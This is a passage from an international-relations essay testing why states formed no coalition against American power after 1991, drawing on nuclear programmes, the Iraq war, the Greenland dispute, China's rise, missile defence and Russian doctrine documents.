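The preponderance explanation has difficulty accounting for these countries, because it implies that weaker states should be the least willing to resist. Jeffrey Taliaferro, in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, observes that scholars had spent twenty-five years looking for balancing by Russia, China, France and India, while Iraq, North Korea and Iran were the ones doing it. The states with the least chance of success were resisting the most. Brooks and Wohlforth could reply that a few North Korean warheads barely reduced the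 American lead, so building them was not an attempt to restore a balance of power. That reply is fair, but it narrows their claim, as their answer about China's regional build-up did.

Some frightened governments in these countries treated a nuclear bomb as a substitute for an ally they could not find. This supports the nuclear explanation because it makes it more plausible that Russia and China, which already had nuclear weapons, felt less need for allies. But all three explanations fit the failure of Iraq and Serbia to find a protector. Russia may have stood aside because its own survival was safe, because it was too weak to fight NATO in the Balkans, or because it did not think it would be the next target.

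Another difficulty is that most states without nuclear weapons did not behave like Iraq or North Korea. Taliaferro asks why so few states were recalcitrant if every country without a deterrent faced extreme self-help. Monteiro replies that a state is more likely to resist when the United States protects its regional rival, and that hostile ideology can play a part. Both answers concern whether a country expects American hostility. The lack of a nuclear force seems to have driven states to act only when they also thought they might need one, as the benign-intent explanation would predict.

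Geography may have discouraged some hostile states too. Monteiro argues that Cuba and Venezuela did not seek nuclear weapons because any attempt so close to the United States would have provoked an attack. This explanation is plausible, but it lets his theory fit both states that tried to build a bomb and those that did not.

### Did unipolarity encourage nuclear programmes?

Michael Beckley raises a more direct objection in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues. If American dominance made weak states more eager for nuclear weapons, some should have started new programmes after 1991, but he writes that none did. Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea had all begun theirs during the Cold War. He adds that states usually want nuclear weapons because of a local enemy, whatever the global distribution of power. Even during the Cold War, many states with a superpower protector considered building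 a bomb because they feared the protector would abandon them.

Syria is probably an exception to Beckley's claim. In April 2008 American intelligence officials briefed reporters on a reactor in the Syrian desert that Israeli aircraft had destroyed the previous September. They said that Syria and North Korea had begun cooperating on nuclear matters "probably as early as 1997", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. PBS's *CIA presents new evidence of Syria N Korea nuclear link* reported that construction started in 2001. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) said there was good reason to believe that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes.

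The Syrian government denied this for years, but international inspectors have since confirmed much of it. After the fall of Bashar al-Assad, Syria's new government let them visit the sites in August 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor* reports that they found cooling equipment of the kind a reactor needs and about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, most of it in fuel rods. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said the reactor's design was very efficient at producing material for nuclear weapons. But he added that nobody could judge Syria's intentions, according to Antena 3's *Regimul Assad construia în Siria un reactor nuclear*, which cites the Associated Press.

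If the American dates are right and the reactor was for weapons, Beckley's claim is wrong about one country, Syria. The case is weaker evidence for Monteiro's explanation of the cause. Syria had lost its Soviet patron, as his theory requires, but it also had a nuclear-armed enemy in neighboring Israel, which fits Beckley's emphasis on local threats.

Monteiro did not mention Syria in his reply. He argued that most of the states likely to defy the United States already had active nuclear programmes when the Cold War ended, so few were left to start one. He also noted that the United States invaded Iraq partly to end a programme that no longer existed, that Libya and Iran gave way under the threat of force, and that only North Korea succeeded in building a bomb. He credited North Korea's success to its ability to do great damage to South Korea in a war. In his view, the lack of a protector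 made a bomb more valuable to these states and made it safer for the United States to attack them.

His reply explains why the number of new programmes is a poor measure of how many governments wanted a bomb. The invasion of Iraq gave other governments a reason to want one and a warning about what might happen if they tried to get one. But the reply does not establish that these states wanted nuclear weapons more after 1991 than before. Both men agree that a weak state facing a stronger enemy has good reason to want a bomb, and that matters more for explaining why no coalition formed.

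Beckley also argues that the United States has less reason to attack small states when no rival superpower can exploit their defiance, so its promises not to attack should be easier to believe. The invasion of Iraq is strong evidence against this argument.

### The country that did not exist

Monteiro says that the unipolar period is too short to test his theory and that his cases only illustrate it. Eleven countries is a very small sample, and their decisions were not independent. Libya, Iran and North Korea all watched the invasion of Iraq and were partly reacting to it. Statistical studies of whether nuclear-armed states form fewer alliances can use more cases, but many of those cases come from the Cold War.

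Countries' relations with the United States also influenced whether they built nuclear weapons. China built them after American threats in the 1950s and kept them because it still had powerful enemies. West Germany and Japan did without them largely because they had lost a war to the United States and then gained its protection. Comparing China with Japan therefore also means comparing a former American enemy with an American ally. If nuclear weapons reduced China's need for allies but its greater fear of the United States increased that need, the two effects could cancel out, and the weapons would appear to make no difference.

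The most useful case would be a rich country that was hostile to the United States and had no nuclear weapons, such as a Japan that had broken with Washington in 1995 and expected to be attacked. If it had urgently sought an alliance with China or Russia, the preponderance explanation would look weak, because a large American lead would not have stopped a frightened state from trying. If an equally rich and hostile state with a secure nuclear force had then shown no interest in allies, the nuclear explanation would have strong support. No such pair existed, and one is unlikely in any period, because a rich state that feared the United States would probably soon acquire nuclear weapons.

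Iran before 2018 came closest, with about 80 million people, large oil revenues, a hostile relationship with Washington and no nuclear weapons. Russia sold it weapons and finished its first nuclear power station, and China bought its oil, but neither promised to defend it. Both voted for four rounds of United Nations sanctions against it between 2006 and 2010. But Iran was too weak to add much to a coalition, so Russia and China's caution is weak evidence of how they would have answered a request from a country as rich as Japan.

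## Evidence from changes in American conduct, power and nuclear threat since 1991

Comparing a country with its own past removes some of the uncertainty that comes with comparing different countries, as long as only one of the three causes changes in between. These causes are American conduct, the American lead in power and the danger to other countries' nuclear forces. China and Japan differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference mattered, but China had the same neighbours, the same ruling party and the same quarrel over Taiwan in 2020 as in 1995. All three causes changed after 1991, and for about twenty-five years they changed mostly at different times.

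### NATO moves east

NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999 and seven more countries in 2004, including three that had been part of the Soviet Union. Monteiro's theory predicts that Russia would arm in response, and supporters of the benign-intent explanation would also expect it to react.

At first Russia did little except protest against NATO enlargement. Paul (2005) found that enlargement had drawn no strong reaction from Moscow. Russian forces were shrinking. Brooks and Wohlforth (2005) write in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* that Russia's military power declined from 1992 to 1998, probably more steeply than any other major state's ever had in peacetime. By 2000 only a fifth of Russia's weapons in service were modern, compared with 60 to 80 per cent in NATO countries.

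The Kosovo war began less than two weeks after the first new members since the Cold War joined NATO. Russia suspended its cooperation agreements with NATO, withdrew its military mission from Brussels and held exercises with Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Tajikistan. It had few other potential partners. China helped it block United Nations approval of the war, but Paul notes that almost every other European government supported the bombing, including Russia's former Warsaw Pact allies.

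Russia began to rearm seriously only after its army performed badly in a short war with Georgia in 2008. By then, oil revenue had restored its public finances, and NATO had promised that Georgia and Ukraine would one day become members. Russia may have waited until it could afford new weapons, as supporters of the preponderance explanation would expect, or it may have become more alarmed when NATO promised membership to countries that mattered more to Russia. Either way, an unwelcome change in American policy was not enough by itself to make Russia rearm while it was poor.

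Russia used its new strength against neighbours outside NATO, seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Finland and Sweden then joined NATO. They allied with the United States, the stronger but more distant power, for protection against Russia, as Walt's balance-of-threat theory would predict.

### Iraq and the argument over soft balancing

The invasion of Iraq is a better test of the effect of American conduct because the American lead in power was about the same in 2003 as in 2001. The George W. Bush administration had announced that it might attack states suspected of developing weapons of mass destruction. It then overthrew Iraq's government without the Security Council's approval and against the opposition of France, Germany, Russia and China. Scholars disagree over whether that opposition was a form of balancing.

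Pape (2005) argued in *Soft Balancing against the United States* that governments had begun soft balancing, using institutions, economic policy and diplomacy to delay or undermine American plans. He warned that they could turn to arms and alliances if the United States kept acting aggressively on its own, and he wanted it to stop using preventive war as a regular policy.

Paul looked for limited diplomatic coalitions, mainly at the United Nations, that carried an implied threat of something stronger. He expected them when a leading state worries others without endangering their independence, provides economic and military benefits that nobody else could replace, and cannot easily punish its opponents because they avoid a direct military challenge. He thought the governments opposing the Iraq war feared that an American success would encourage more such wars. Because they refused to authorise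 the war, many countries that might have sent troops did not.

Lieber and Alexander (2005), in *Waiting for Balancing*, found no good evidence that major powers were balancing. Like other critics, they regard soft balancing as ordinary diplomatic friction. They argued that no coalition had formed because American strategy threatened only a few governments and terrorist groups, while most countries either shared American aims or had no direct stake in the conflict. This is a version of the benign-intent explanation, although it does not require anyone to admire the United States.

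Brooks and Wohlforth proposed the most demanding test of soft balancing. An action qualifies only if the government would not have taken it had the United States been less powerful. A government might instead oppose Washington to make money, deal with a regional problem, stop a policy it thinks mistaken, or win votes at home. To separate these motives from balancing, they asked whether a policy would constrain the United States or shift power away from it, and whether the government was willing to give up anything else it valued to pursue it. They gave little weight to speeches about a multipolar world, because a government gives up nothing by making them and can use them for many purposes.

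Brooks and Wohlforth thought Russia's arms sales to China were in some respects the strongest case, because modern weapons were going to an army that could use them. But only a tenth of Russian defence companies received state orders in 2001, and exports kept the industry in business. They concluded that Russia would have been just as eager to sell if the United States had cut its military spending by two-thirds. They explained Russia's nuclear cooperation with Iran in a similar way. The reactor Russia was building there was worth up to $1 billion. When evidence of Iran's weapons-related work emerged in 2002 and 2003, Moscow pressed Tehran to accept stricter inspections.

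The European Union's plan for a 60,000-strong reaction force also failed their test. European officials wanted the force for crises like those in the Balkans, in case the Americans were unwilling to help next time. It would have complemented American power. While politicians talked about independence, total EU military spending was falling.

Twenty years later, Paul, He and Wivel (2025), in *Soft balancing in the regions*, replied that "soft balancing" refers to concerted efforts to weaken and delegitimise a threatening policy, not to everyday friction. They argue that without the term, scholars cannot explain much of how states responded to American power before about 2011 and to Chinese power until 2014. They concede that scholars who use the term disagree about what it includes. They also note that others have applied it outside the unipolar period, for instance to Latin American governments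 that resisted American military intervention between 1898 and 1936.

That wider use makes soft balancing a better general description of how weaker states resist stronger ones, but it weakens the case that France and Germany behaved unusually in 2003. If states have always resisted in this way, we can learn little about unipolarity from the behaviour. Brooks and Wohlforth are more convincing about the motives in their cases, but their test cannot distinguish a contented government from one that has given up. A government facing an overwhelming rival has good reason to resist only in ways that require little sacrifice, so its unwillingness to sacrifice more does not prove that it felt safe.

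American policy changed before Pape's warning could be fully tested. The last American combat forces left Iraq in 2011. Before then, no European country armed itself against the United States, and France rejoined NATO's military command in 2009 after more than forty years outside it. China's official military budget had been growing by about a tenth a year since well before the invasion, and it showed no obvious jump afterwards. A distant war, however unpopular, did not make the major powers combine against the United States. This counts against a simple version of the benign-intent explanation, in which any American aggression alarms everyone. It counts less against Lieber and Alexander's version, because neither France nor China had much reason to think it would be attacked next.

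### Pressure on allies in 2025 and 2026

A harder test of that explanation began when the United States made demands on its allies. In December 2024 President-elect Donald Trump called American ownership of Greenland "an absolute necessity". Greenland is a self-governing territory of Denmark, a NATO member. In January 2025 Trump refused to rule out taking it by force, and in April he announced tariffs on nearly all American trading partners. American military power and the nuclear balance in Europe changed little over these months, so the main change was in American conduct.

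The dispute was at its worst in January 2026. According to NDTV's *A Timeline Of Trump's Interest In Greenland Since 2019*, Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, said an American takeover would mean the end of NATO, and other European leaders signed a statement defending Greenland's sovereignty. Denmark announced a larger military presence in the Arctic, and several allies sent small numbers of troops to Greenland. Trump then threatened a 10 per cent tariff on goods from eight European countries. On 21 January he withdrew the threat, saying he had agreed the outline of a deal with NATO's secretary-general.

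The troops were officially there for reconnaissance, but Danish media later reported that Denmark had prepared to fight and had sent explosives and blood supplies. If so, this was the closest that American allies came to military balancing against the United States since 1991. The deployment partly meets Brooks and Wohlforth's standard, since the eight governments kept to their position despite facing a costly tariff. But the forces were far too small to defeat an American landing. At most they made a landing politically harder, because American soldiers might have had to shoot at allies.

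Some European officials think their unity made Washington back down, according to Lawfare. American share prices had also fallen sharply the day before, so it is uncertain how much their unity contributed. Only Britain and France, of the eight countries, had nuclear weapons, but all eight took much the same position, so having their own nuclear weapons made no visible difference to how they responded to the United States.

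In September, the three governments signed an agreement that recognises Danish sovereignty, allows the United States to expand its existing base and set up two more defence areas, and bars bases belonging to countries outside NATO, as WVIA's *U.S. and Denmark reach deal to build U.S. military presence in Greenland* (2026) reports. Keyton (2026), in *Trump's push to acquire Greenland almost broke NATO*, judged the gain small compared with the distrust the dispute had caused, since a 1951 treaty already gave American forces wide access. The agreement did not quite end the argument. In late November, Danish officials corrected Trump after he again said that the United States had obtained the island, according to Percival (2026) in *Denmark hits back at Trump over "we got Greenland" claim*.

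Allies hedged by reducing their dependence on the United States without breaking with it. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued for this at Davos in January 2026, and the European Union concluded a trade agreement with India in the same month. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will U.S. Allies Succeed in Hedging Against the United States?* warned that moving away from the United States would be difficult.

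European governments also rearmed. The EU offered its members €150 billion in defence loans, and NATO governments promised in 2025 to raise defence-related spending to 5 per cent of national income by 2035. But Trump had demanded that increase, and most of the new forces were meant to defend against Russia, especially if American troops left. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said in February 2026 that he was discussing European nuclear deterrence with France. A country that feared losing American protection would do this. In 2005, Brooks and Wohlforth had found the same fear behind European defence plans.

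Public opinion was similar by the end of 2026. Világgazdaság's *Sokan akarnak önálló európai hadsereget, de a NATO-t sem engednék el* (2026) reports a survey by the research institute GLOBSEC in which more than a third of Europeans in the countries covered saw the United States as a security threat. The share was about half in Britain and France, and only Germany had a majority. Yet 77 per cent of respondents in the NATO countries surveyed would vote to stay in the alliance. The question about threats did not separate people who feared an American attack from those who feared an American departure, and the two groups would want different policies.

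In January 2026 Stephen Walt asked, in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* in Foreign Policy, whether friendly states were beginning to balance against the United States. By November they had taken a few steps toward balancing but had not formed a coalition. The condition for joining a coalition, set out earlier, shows how states can stay out even if fear rises a great deal. With no nuclear force and p, the chance of an American attack, at 0.005, Germany's benefit from joining was 0.05. If p rises tenfold, the benefit becomes 0.5, still half the cost of 1. The cost may also be higher for a country that needs American help against Russia.

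The episode partly supports the benign-intent explanation, because worse American conduct produced more resistance. But much of the trust disappeared and a coalition still did not form, so something besides trust kept these countries out of one, most likely American strength and the allies' need for protection. Two years is a short time, though, and the United States withdrew its most serious threat before anyone had to choose between fighting and giving up Greenland.

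### China closes part of the gap

Supporters of the preponderance explanation expect balancing to increase as the American lead shrinks. The table gives approximate ratios, calculated from World Bank figures for economic output at market exchange rates and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates of military spending.

| Year | Chinese economy as a share of the American | Chinese military spending as a share of the American |
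|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 6% | 3% |
| 2000 | 12% | 7% |
| 2010 | 40% | 14% |
| 2020 | 69% | 33% |
| 2024 | 64% | 31% |

By this measure, China's economy reached about three-quarters the size of the American economy in 2021 and has since shrunk relative to it. The United States once spent more than thirty times as much as China on its military and now spends about three times as much.

China's behaviour changed as well. In the 1990s its government mostly avoided confrontation. Between 2013 and 2015 it built artificial islands in the South China Sea and then put runways and missiles on some of them. It opened its first overseas military base, in Djibouti, in 2017. By about 2020 its navy had more warships than the US Navy, although American ships were larger on average. It launched its third aircraft carrier in 2022.

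Supporters of the preponderance explanation would predict roughly this. The strict nuclear explanation does not account for it, since American conventional forces posed no obvious risk to China's survival in 2013. But two facts weaken this evidence. China's military spending stayed a small and fairly steady share of its income, so the larger navy may reflect growing wealth rather than a decision that balancing had become worthwhile. China also signed no new defence treaties.

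China and Russia's combined military spending rose from about a sixth of American spending in 2006 to nearly half in 2024, so a coalition between them would have become much more powerful. If weakness had been the main obstacle to a coalition, the two countries should have moved closer as the gap with the United States narrowed. They did, but unevenly. The gap narrowed fastest between 2000 and 2015, while the biggest steps towards closer relations followed the Western sanctions on Russia in 2014 and 2022. This timing fits the quarrel over Ukraine better than the change in relative power.

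### Missile defences and a disarming strike

In June 2002 the United States withdrew from the 1972 treaty that limited defences against long-range missiles. It later deployed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, chiefly to stop a few missiles from North Korea. They would make little difference to a Russian attack with hundreds of warheads. The danger for a smaller nuclear power is that an enemy might destroy most of its missiles in a first strike and then shoot down the rest.

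Suppose that China has 20 missiles able to reach the United States, roughly its position in 2002, and that an American first strike destroys 90 percent of them, leaving two. If the United States fires four interceptors at each incoming missile, its 44 interceptors can engage eleven, so even a poor system would have a chance of stopping both. If China has 300 missiles, a strike that destroys the same proportion leaves 30, and at least 19 get through even if the interceptors stop all eleven they engage.

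In 2006 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that American forces had become good enough for the first part of such an attack. They modelled a surprise peacetime strike on Russia's nuclear forces and concluded that it would have a good chance of destroying every Russian weapon able to reach the United States. American missiles had become more accurate, while Russia had let much of its arsenal decay. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, stress that Lieber and Press were describing this advantage rather than recommending it. Lieber and Press also recognised that an enemy who feared a first strike might act rashly. Their calculation depended on complete surprise, and no American president would have known beforehand whether it was right.

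These threats to second-strike forces are the most direct test of the nuclear explanation. If it is right, the threatened states should have responded quickly, but in the first years they hardly responded. Russia signed a new agreement with the United States to reduce nuclear weapons only weeks before the treaty on missile defences ended. Paul observed in 2005 that missile defences had produced no major balancing effort from Russia or China, although a working system would weaken both countries' deterrents.

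Russia and China did respond later. Russia introduced new mobile missiles and submarines from about 2010, and in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several weapons designed to get past missile defences, including a manoeuvring glider and a nuclear-powered torpedo. China began developing road-mobile missiles before 2002 and deployed its first long-range ones in about 2006, but its stockpile stayed between 200 and 300 warheads for years. In 2021 researchers studying satellite photographs found that it was building about 300 new missile silos. In December 2025 the US Defense Department reported that China's stockpile had remained in the low 600s through 2024 and that it expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Even 1,000 would be far fewer than the roughly 3,700 in the American military stockpile.

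Russia and China protected themselves mainly with their own weapons, which fits the nuclear explanation. Relatedly, Preble and Ruiz criticise advocates of nuclear superiority for assuming that Russia and China would do nothing to avoid being disarmed. But China, despite having nuclear weapons, still wanted a partner for at least one part of its defence. Putin announced in 2019 that Russia was helping China with a system to give early warning of a missile attack, which would help Chinese missiles escape a first strike.

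The main problem is that China's leaders tolerated a weak deterrent for so long after 2002, which is odd if they relied heavily on a secure one. A lack of money does not explain the delay, because Chinese military spending had risen to about a third of the American level by 2016, when the number of warheads had hardly changed. China's leaders may have thought that a few surviving missiles were enough to deter an attack, or that an attacker's doubt about destroying every missile was enough, as Waltz believed. Or they may not have expected an American attack until relations became much worse. This second explanation makes China's nuclear response depend on its view of American intentions, as supporters of the benign-intent explanation would say it does.

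China may also have built the new warheads to discourage the United States from using nuclear threats in a war over Taiwan, which would give China more freedom to use conventional forces there. In that case China was trying to improve its bargaining position and not simply to survive. The number of silos is not enough to determine whether this was its aim.

### Nuclear states with partners

If nuclear weapons make allies unnecessary, the growing cooperation among Russia, China and North Korea needs an explanation. The friendship treaty that Russia and China signed in 2001 obliges them to consult if either is threatened, but Brooks and Wohlforth point out that it contains nothing like a promise of mutual defence. At the time, the two countries traded little and distrusted each other, and Russia sold India more advanced weapons than it sold China.

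Russia and China are much closer now. Annual trade between them grew from about $11 billion in 2001 to roughly $245 billion in 2024. Russian and Chinese bombers have flown joint patrols near Japan since 2019. In February 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, the two governments declared that their friendship had "no limits". China has since bought large amounts of Russian oil and sold Russia electronics and machine tools that its arms factories need.

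China's support for Russia still has limits in practice. China has not acknowledged sending Russia weapons, and large Chinese banks have restricted some business with Russian customers for fear of American sanctions. By Brooks and Wohlforth's standard, China makes some sacrifices to keep an important opponent of the United States from losing, but avoids the largest ones. This goes beyond ordinary diplomacy, but it is not a coalition in the sense used for 1813 or 1941, because neither country has promised to fight for the other.

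The treaty that Putin and Kim Jong Un signed in June 2024 commits Russia and North Korea to defend each other. If an armed invasion puts one country in a state of war, the other must provide military and other help without delay, consistent with the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter and with each country's laws. The treaty does not name the United States, but it would cover an American invasion of North Korea. In late 2024 North Korea sent about 11,000 soldiers to help Russia recover land in the Kursk region that Ukrainian troops had occupied that August.

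Whether this treaty breaks the record of no hostile alliance among major powers depends on whether North Korea is a major power. It is not one by the usual definition, since it has a tiny economy and cannot send large forces far without a partner's transport, but it is by Monteiro's definition because it has nuclear weapons. He would then have to accept that two major powers have signed a defence treaty that covers war with the United States. He could reply that the United States had stopped defending the status quo in Russia's region, or at least that it looked that way from Moscow, so his theory no longer predicted restraint. That would make the treaty consistent with his theory, but only by relying on the theory's condition about American conduct.

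The treaty between Russia and North Korea is a more serious problem for the strict version of the deterrence argument, in which a nuclear force alone removes the need for allies. But the partners do not seem to have been worried mainly about conquest. Russia needed shells and soldiers for a war it had chosen to fight, while North Korea wanted money, food and military technology. Nuclear weapons did not keep Ukraine, which has none, from entering Russia's Kursk region, but the fighting there does not show that Russia needed North Korea's help to survive as a state.

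### Holding back Chinese technology

Monteiro's other condition is that the leading state let its rivals' economies grow. The United States did so for about twenty-five years after 1991, and helped China join the World Trade Organization in 2001. It began raising tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018. In October 2022 it barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them, and it tightened these controls in 2023 and 2024. If Monteiro is right, a serious attempt at economic containment should have led China to build up its military faster.

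The timing gives him little support. China was already building its missile silos by 2021, more than a year before the chip controls, so they cannot have started the nuclear build-up. Its official military budget rose by a little over 7 per cent every year from 2022 to 2025, with no obvious change in pace. But official figures leave out part of Chinese spending, and armed forces take years to expand, so a later increase remains possible.

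China responded mainly with economic measures. It put tens of billions of dollars into its own chip industry and restricted exports of gallium, germanium and, in 2025, rare earths, which foreign manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in October 2025, each side suspended some of its measures. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip than had previously been allowed. China had obtained part of what it wanted without forming a coalition or visibly changing its military plans. This resembles the behaviour Layne expected when he argued that a sensible government would outlast economic pressure rather than run greater military risks.

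Monteiro could reasonably reply that the controls slowed one industry without strangling China. They covered a small though important part of the economy, China's trade surplus reached about $1 trillion in 2024, and its economy was still growing by about 5 per cent a year, according to official figures. But his condition then needs a threshold for how severe a restriction must be. Without one, his supporters can dismiss any restriction China tolerates as too mild to count and say that any restriction followed by an arms build-up was severe enough.

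### Several changes at once

Until about 2017, one of the three causes often changed while the other two stayed fairly steady. After that, all three moved in the direction that should make balancing against the United States more likely. The American national security strategy of December 2017 described China and Russia as rivals trying to reshape the world against American interests, and tariffs and technology controls followed. China's economy approached its peak size relative to the American economy. The United States kept improving its missile defences and modernising its nuclear forces, and Preble and Ruiz put the cost of the nuclear modernisation at $1.7 trillion and rising.

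These changes also affected one another. Washington became more hostile partly because China had grown stronger, and China's additional warheads then became an argument for more American ones. In 2023, for example, a bipartisan commission advised that the United States needed a larger or different nuclear force to face Russia and China together. In *The Predatory Hegemon* (2026), which mainly criticizes the second Trump administration, Walt blames confrontational American policies during the unipolar era for driving China and Russia together. A critic could answer that growing Chinese power would have produced much the same confrontation under any American president.

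The condition for joining a coalition illustrates how little the recent record can settle. In the earlier example, joining had a benefit of 0.05 and a cost of 1. Suppose that between 2016 and 2022 the chance of an American attack doubled from 0.05 to 0.1, nuclear protection fell from 0.9 to 0.8, and the share of the danger a coalition could remove doubled from 0.1 to 0.2. The benefit would rise eightfold to 0.4, enough to make closer cooperation attractive but not enough for a promise to fight. Each change doubles the benefit, so cancelling any one of them would leave it at 0.2. A historian who saw only that Russia and China had grown closer could attribute this to any of the three changes.

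American conduct towards Russia changed again in 2025, when Trump reopened direct talks with Moscow over Ukraine and put more pressure on allies than on Putin. Russia's partnership with China did not noticeably weaken, although it should have begun to if American hostility had been the only thing holding the two countries together. By then, though, Russia depended heavily on Chinese buyers and suppliers, and Putin could not be sure that the next American president would continue the policy.

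## Evidence from what Chinese and Russian leaders wrote and said

The timing of events cannot show whether Moscow drew closer to Beijing because it feared the United States or because China had become a more useful partner. Each of the three explanations is partly a claim about what leaders were thinking, which they sometimes wrote down. The strongest evidence for the nuclear explanation would be a statement by a Russian or Chinese leader that the country needed no allies against the United States because its nuclear forces already protected it. A statement that resistance was hopeless would support the preponderance explanation, and a statement that American power was no danger would support the benign-intent explanation.

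### Paul's claim about nuclear reassurance

Paul comes close to reporting such a belief, since the first reason he gives for why second-rank powers did not fear conquest is that they had nuclear weapons. But he quotes nobody in any of these governments who thought so, and his footnote cites only books by political scientists. Three pages earlier he writes that Russian and Chinese defence plans rule out a major war with the United States, but concedes that this is "not stated in so many words".

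Paul is therefore inferring what leaders believed from deterrence theory and from the fact that these states did not balance. The inference is reasonable, but supporters of the nuclear explanation already had both, so his claim adds no separate evidence that leaders felt safe.

### Russian doctrine from 1993 to 2000

Paul's reference for Russia's defence plans is the military doctrine that Vladimir Putin signed in April 2000, which includes a sentence that supports his argument better than any he used. Arms Control Today's *Russia's Military Doctrine* (2000) gives an English translation. The drafters wrote that the threat of direct attack had declined for three reasons: a better international situation, Russia's own peaceful foreign policy, and its military strength, "primarily its nuclear deterrent potential". The Russian government thus credited nuclear weapons with part of its safety,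 but it also credited good relations and did not link the point to alliances.

Russian military doctrine had a different emphasis seven years earlier. The Federation of American Scientists' website has an English text of *The Basic Provisions of the Military Doctrine of the Russian Federation* (1993), which President Boris Yeltsin adopted that November. It states that Russia "regards no state as its enemy". The drafters thought the immediate danger of attack had fallen considerably, and they said Russia's security abroad depended first of all on its relations with its neighbours and the leading powers. They wanted to reduce nuclear forces to the lowest level that would still prevent a large-scale war. This supports the benign-intent explanation fairly directly, although the drafters already listed the expansion of military blocs among the dangers to Russia.

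Russia's security concept of December 1997 comes closest to the evidence that would count most. It covered every kind of danger from crime to invasion, and in it the government explained why Russia could concentrate on its urgent problems at home. According to FAS's *Russian National Security Blueprint* (1997), the government said that relations with the leading states had improved and that there was virtually no threat of large-scale aggression "while its nuclear deterrent potential is preserved". It also gave up any attempt to match the leading states in arms.

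This is direct evidence that Russian officials saw their nuclear forces as a reason to spend less on defence, so it helps explain why Russia did so little internal balancing in the 1990s. It is only indirect evidence about alliances. A government that does not expect an invasion has less need of a partner, but the drafters did not draw that conclusion. In terms of the condition for joining a coalition, they thought p was low and d was high, but did not say which mattered more. They also had a simpler reason to spend less, because they blamed the critical state of the economy for most of the threats to the country and called the existing armed forces a burden on the state.

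The concept also called powerful forces near Russia's borders a potential military danger even when nobody had aggressive intentions towards Russia. This is almost exactly the reasoning that led Waltz to expect a coalition, and it is hard to reconcile with the benign-intent explanation. The concept applied this reasoning to NATO, whose expansion it called a threat to national security.

After the Kosovo war the government rewrote the concept. In the new version (in English in FAS's *National Security Concept of the Russian Federation*, 2000), it accused unnamed states of trying to build a world order on Western domination under American leadership, and said that military threats were growing. At least in public, Russian leaders no longer treated American power as harmless, yet they formed no coalition. They relied mainly on a nuclear force able to inflict a set level of damage on "any aggressor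 state or a coalition of states", a requirement they repeated in the April doctrine that Paul cites. They also widened the circumstances in which Russia might use nuclear weapons first, from a threat to the country's existence to any large conventional attack in a situation critical to its security.

Planners who want a force that can punish a whole coalition are preparing to manage without allies if they have to. This requirement supports the nuclear explanation better than the 1997 passage does, because the government was now describing a growing danger and still turned mainly to its own weapons. But military experts consulted for the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Security Doctrine Emphasizes Nuclear Arms* traced the change to the great weakness of Russia's conventional forces. They said Russia relied on nuclear weapons because it could afford little else, which fits the preponderance explanation.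 The two accounts are compatible, because a large arsenal gives a poor country something cheap to fall back on, and without it the country would have had to look harder for allies.

Russia did want some allies. The 2000 doctrine committed it to a joint defence policy with Belarus and to strengthening a security treaty with other former Soviet republics. These countries could add very little to Russia's protection against the United States, and Moscow probably valued them more as a buffer and sphere of influence.

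Yeltsin was blunter in speech than his officials were on paper. In Beijing in December 1999, angry at American criticism of the war in Chechnya, he said President Clinton seemed to have forgotten that Russia had a full arsenal of nuclear weapons. He was clearly using the arsenal to reject American pressure. But he said this while visiting China, the most likely member of an anti-American coalition, and he did not suggest that the weapons made Chinese support unnecessary. The two security concepts and the political sections of the two doctrines contain no such statement either.

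### Primakov's triangle and the answers to it

One Russian leader did propose something like a coalition. In December 1998, days after American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, Prime Minister Yevgeny Primakov called in Delhi for a "strategic triangle" of Russia, China and India. Reeves (1998), in *Russia seeks new strategic alliance*, reported the proposal as a challenge to the world's only superpower. Russia had thousands of nuclear warheads, so the proposal is evidence against the view that a country with such an arsenal has no interest in partners.

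Primakov's triangle of Russia, China and India is a smaller problem for this argument if he did not intend an alliance. Denisov (2017) finds no Russian doctrinal document of the 1990s that fully describes the triangle, and writes that Primakov never put it into diplomatic practice while in office. According to RFE/RL, most observers at the time dismissed it as rhetoric because the three countries disagreed more often than they agreed. Four years later Primakov denied that he had meant a military or political bloc, and Dawn quotes him as calling the triangle "a geometric figure where ties between the poles should be strengthened". Igor Ivanov, the foreign minister, dismissed the speculation on Russian television as "no more than the product of some minds", Rediff (2002) reported.

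The answers Primakov received from India and China in 1998 are more informative than his plan for a Russia-India-China triangle. RFE/RL reported that his Indian hosts listened politely, while a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Zhu Bangzao, replied that China pursued an independent foreign policy. Iwashita writes in *Primakov Redux* that both countries "immediately rejected" the idea. According to Denisov, both saw it as anti-Western. Chinese officials repeatedly said that China did not join blocs, and India feared that the triangle would restrict its foreign policy.

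Neither government gave a reason that clearly fits only one of the three explanations. Neither said that its nuclear forces made an alliance pointless, that the United States was too strong, or that the United States was harmless. The wish to stay independent is compatible with all three, since a government that does not badly need an ally will value its freedom more than having one.

India's relations with China suggest a more specific obstacle. An Indian official had recently named China as India's main potential enemy. After India's nuclear tests in May 1998, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee justified them in a letter to Clinton by pointing to a nuclear-armed neighbour that had attacked India in 1962, meaning China. The letter is unusually good evidence of motive because Vajpayee was explaining a decision he had just made, although he also had reason to choose an argument that Americans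 would accept. A government that builds a bomb because of China is unlikely to ally with China against the United States a few months later. This fits both Wohlforth's point about neighbouring rivals and Walt's about distance.

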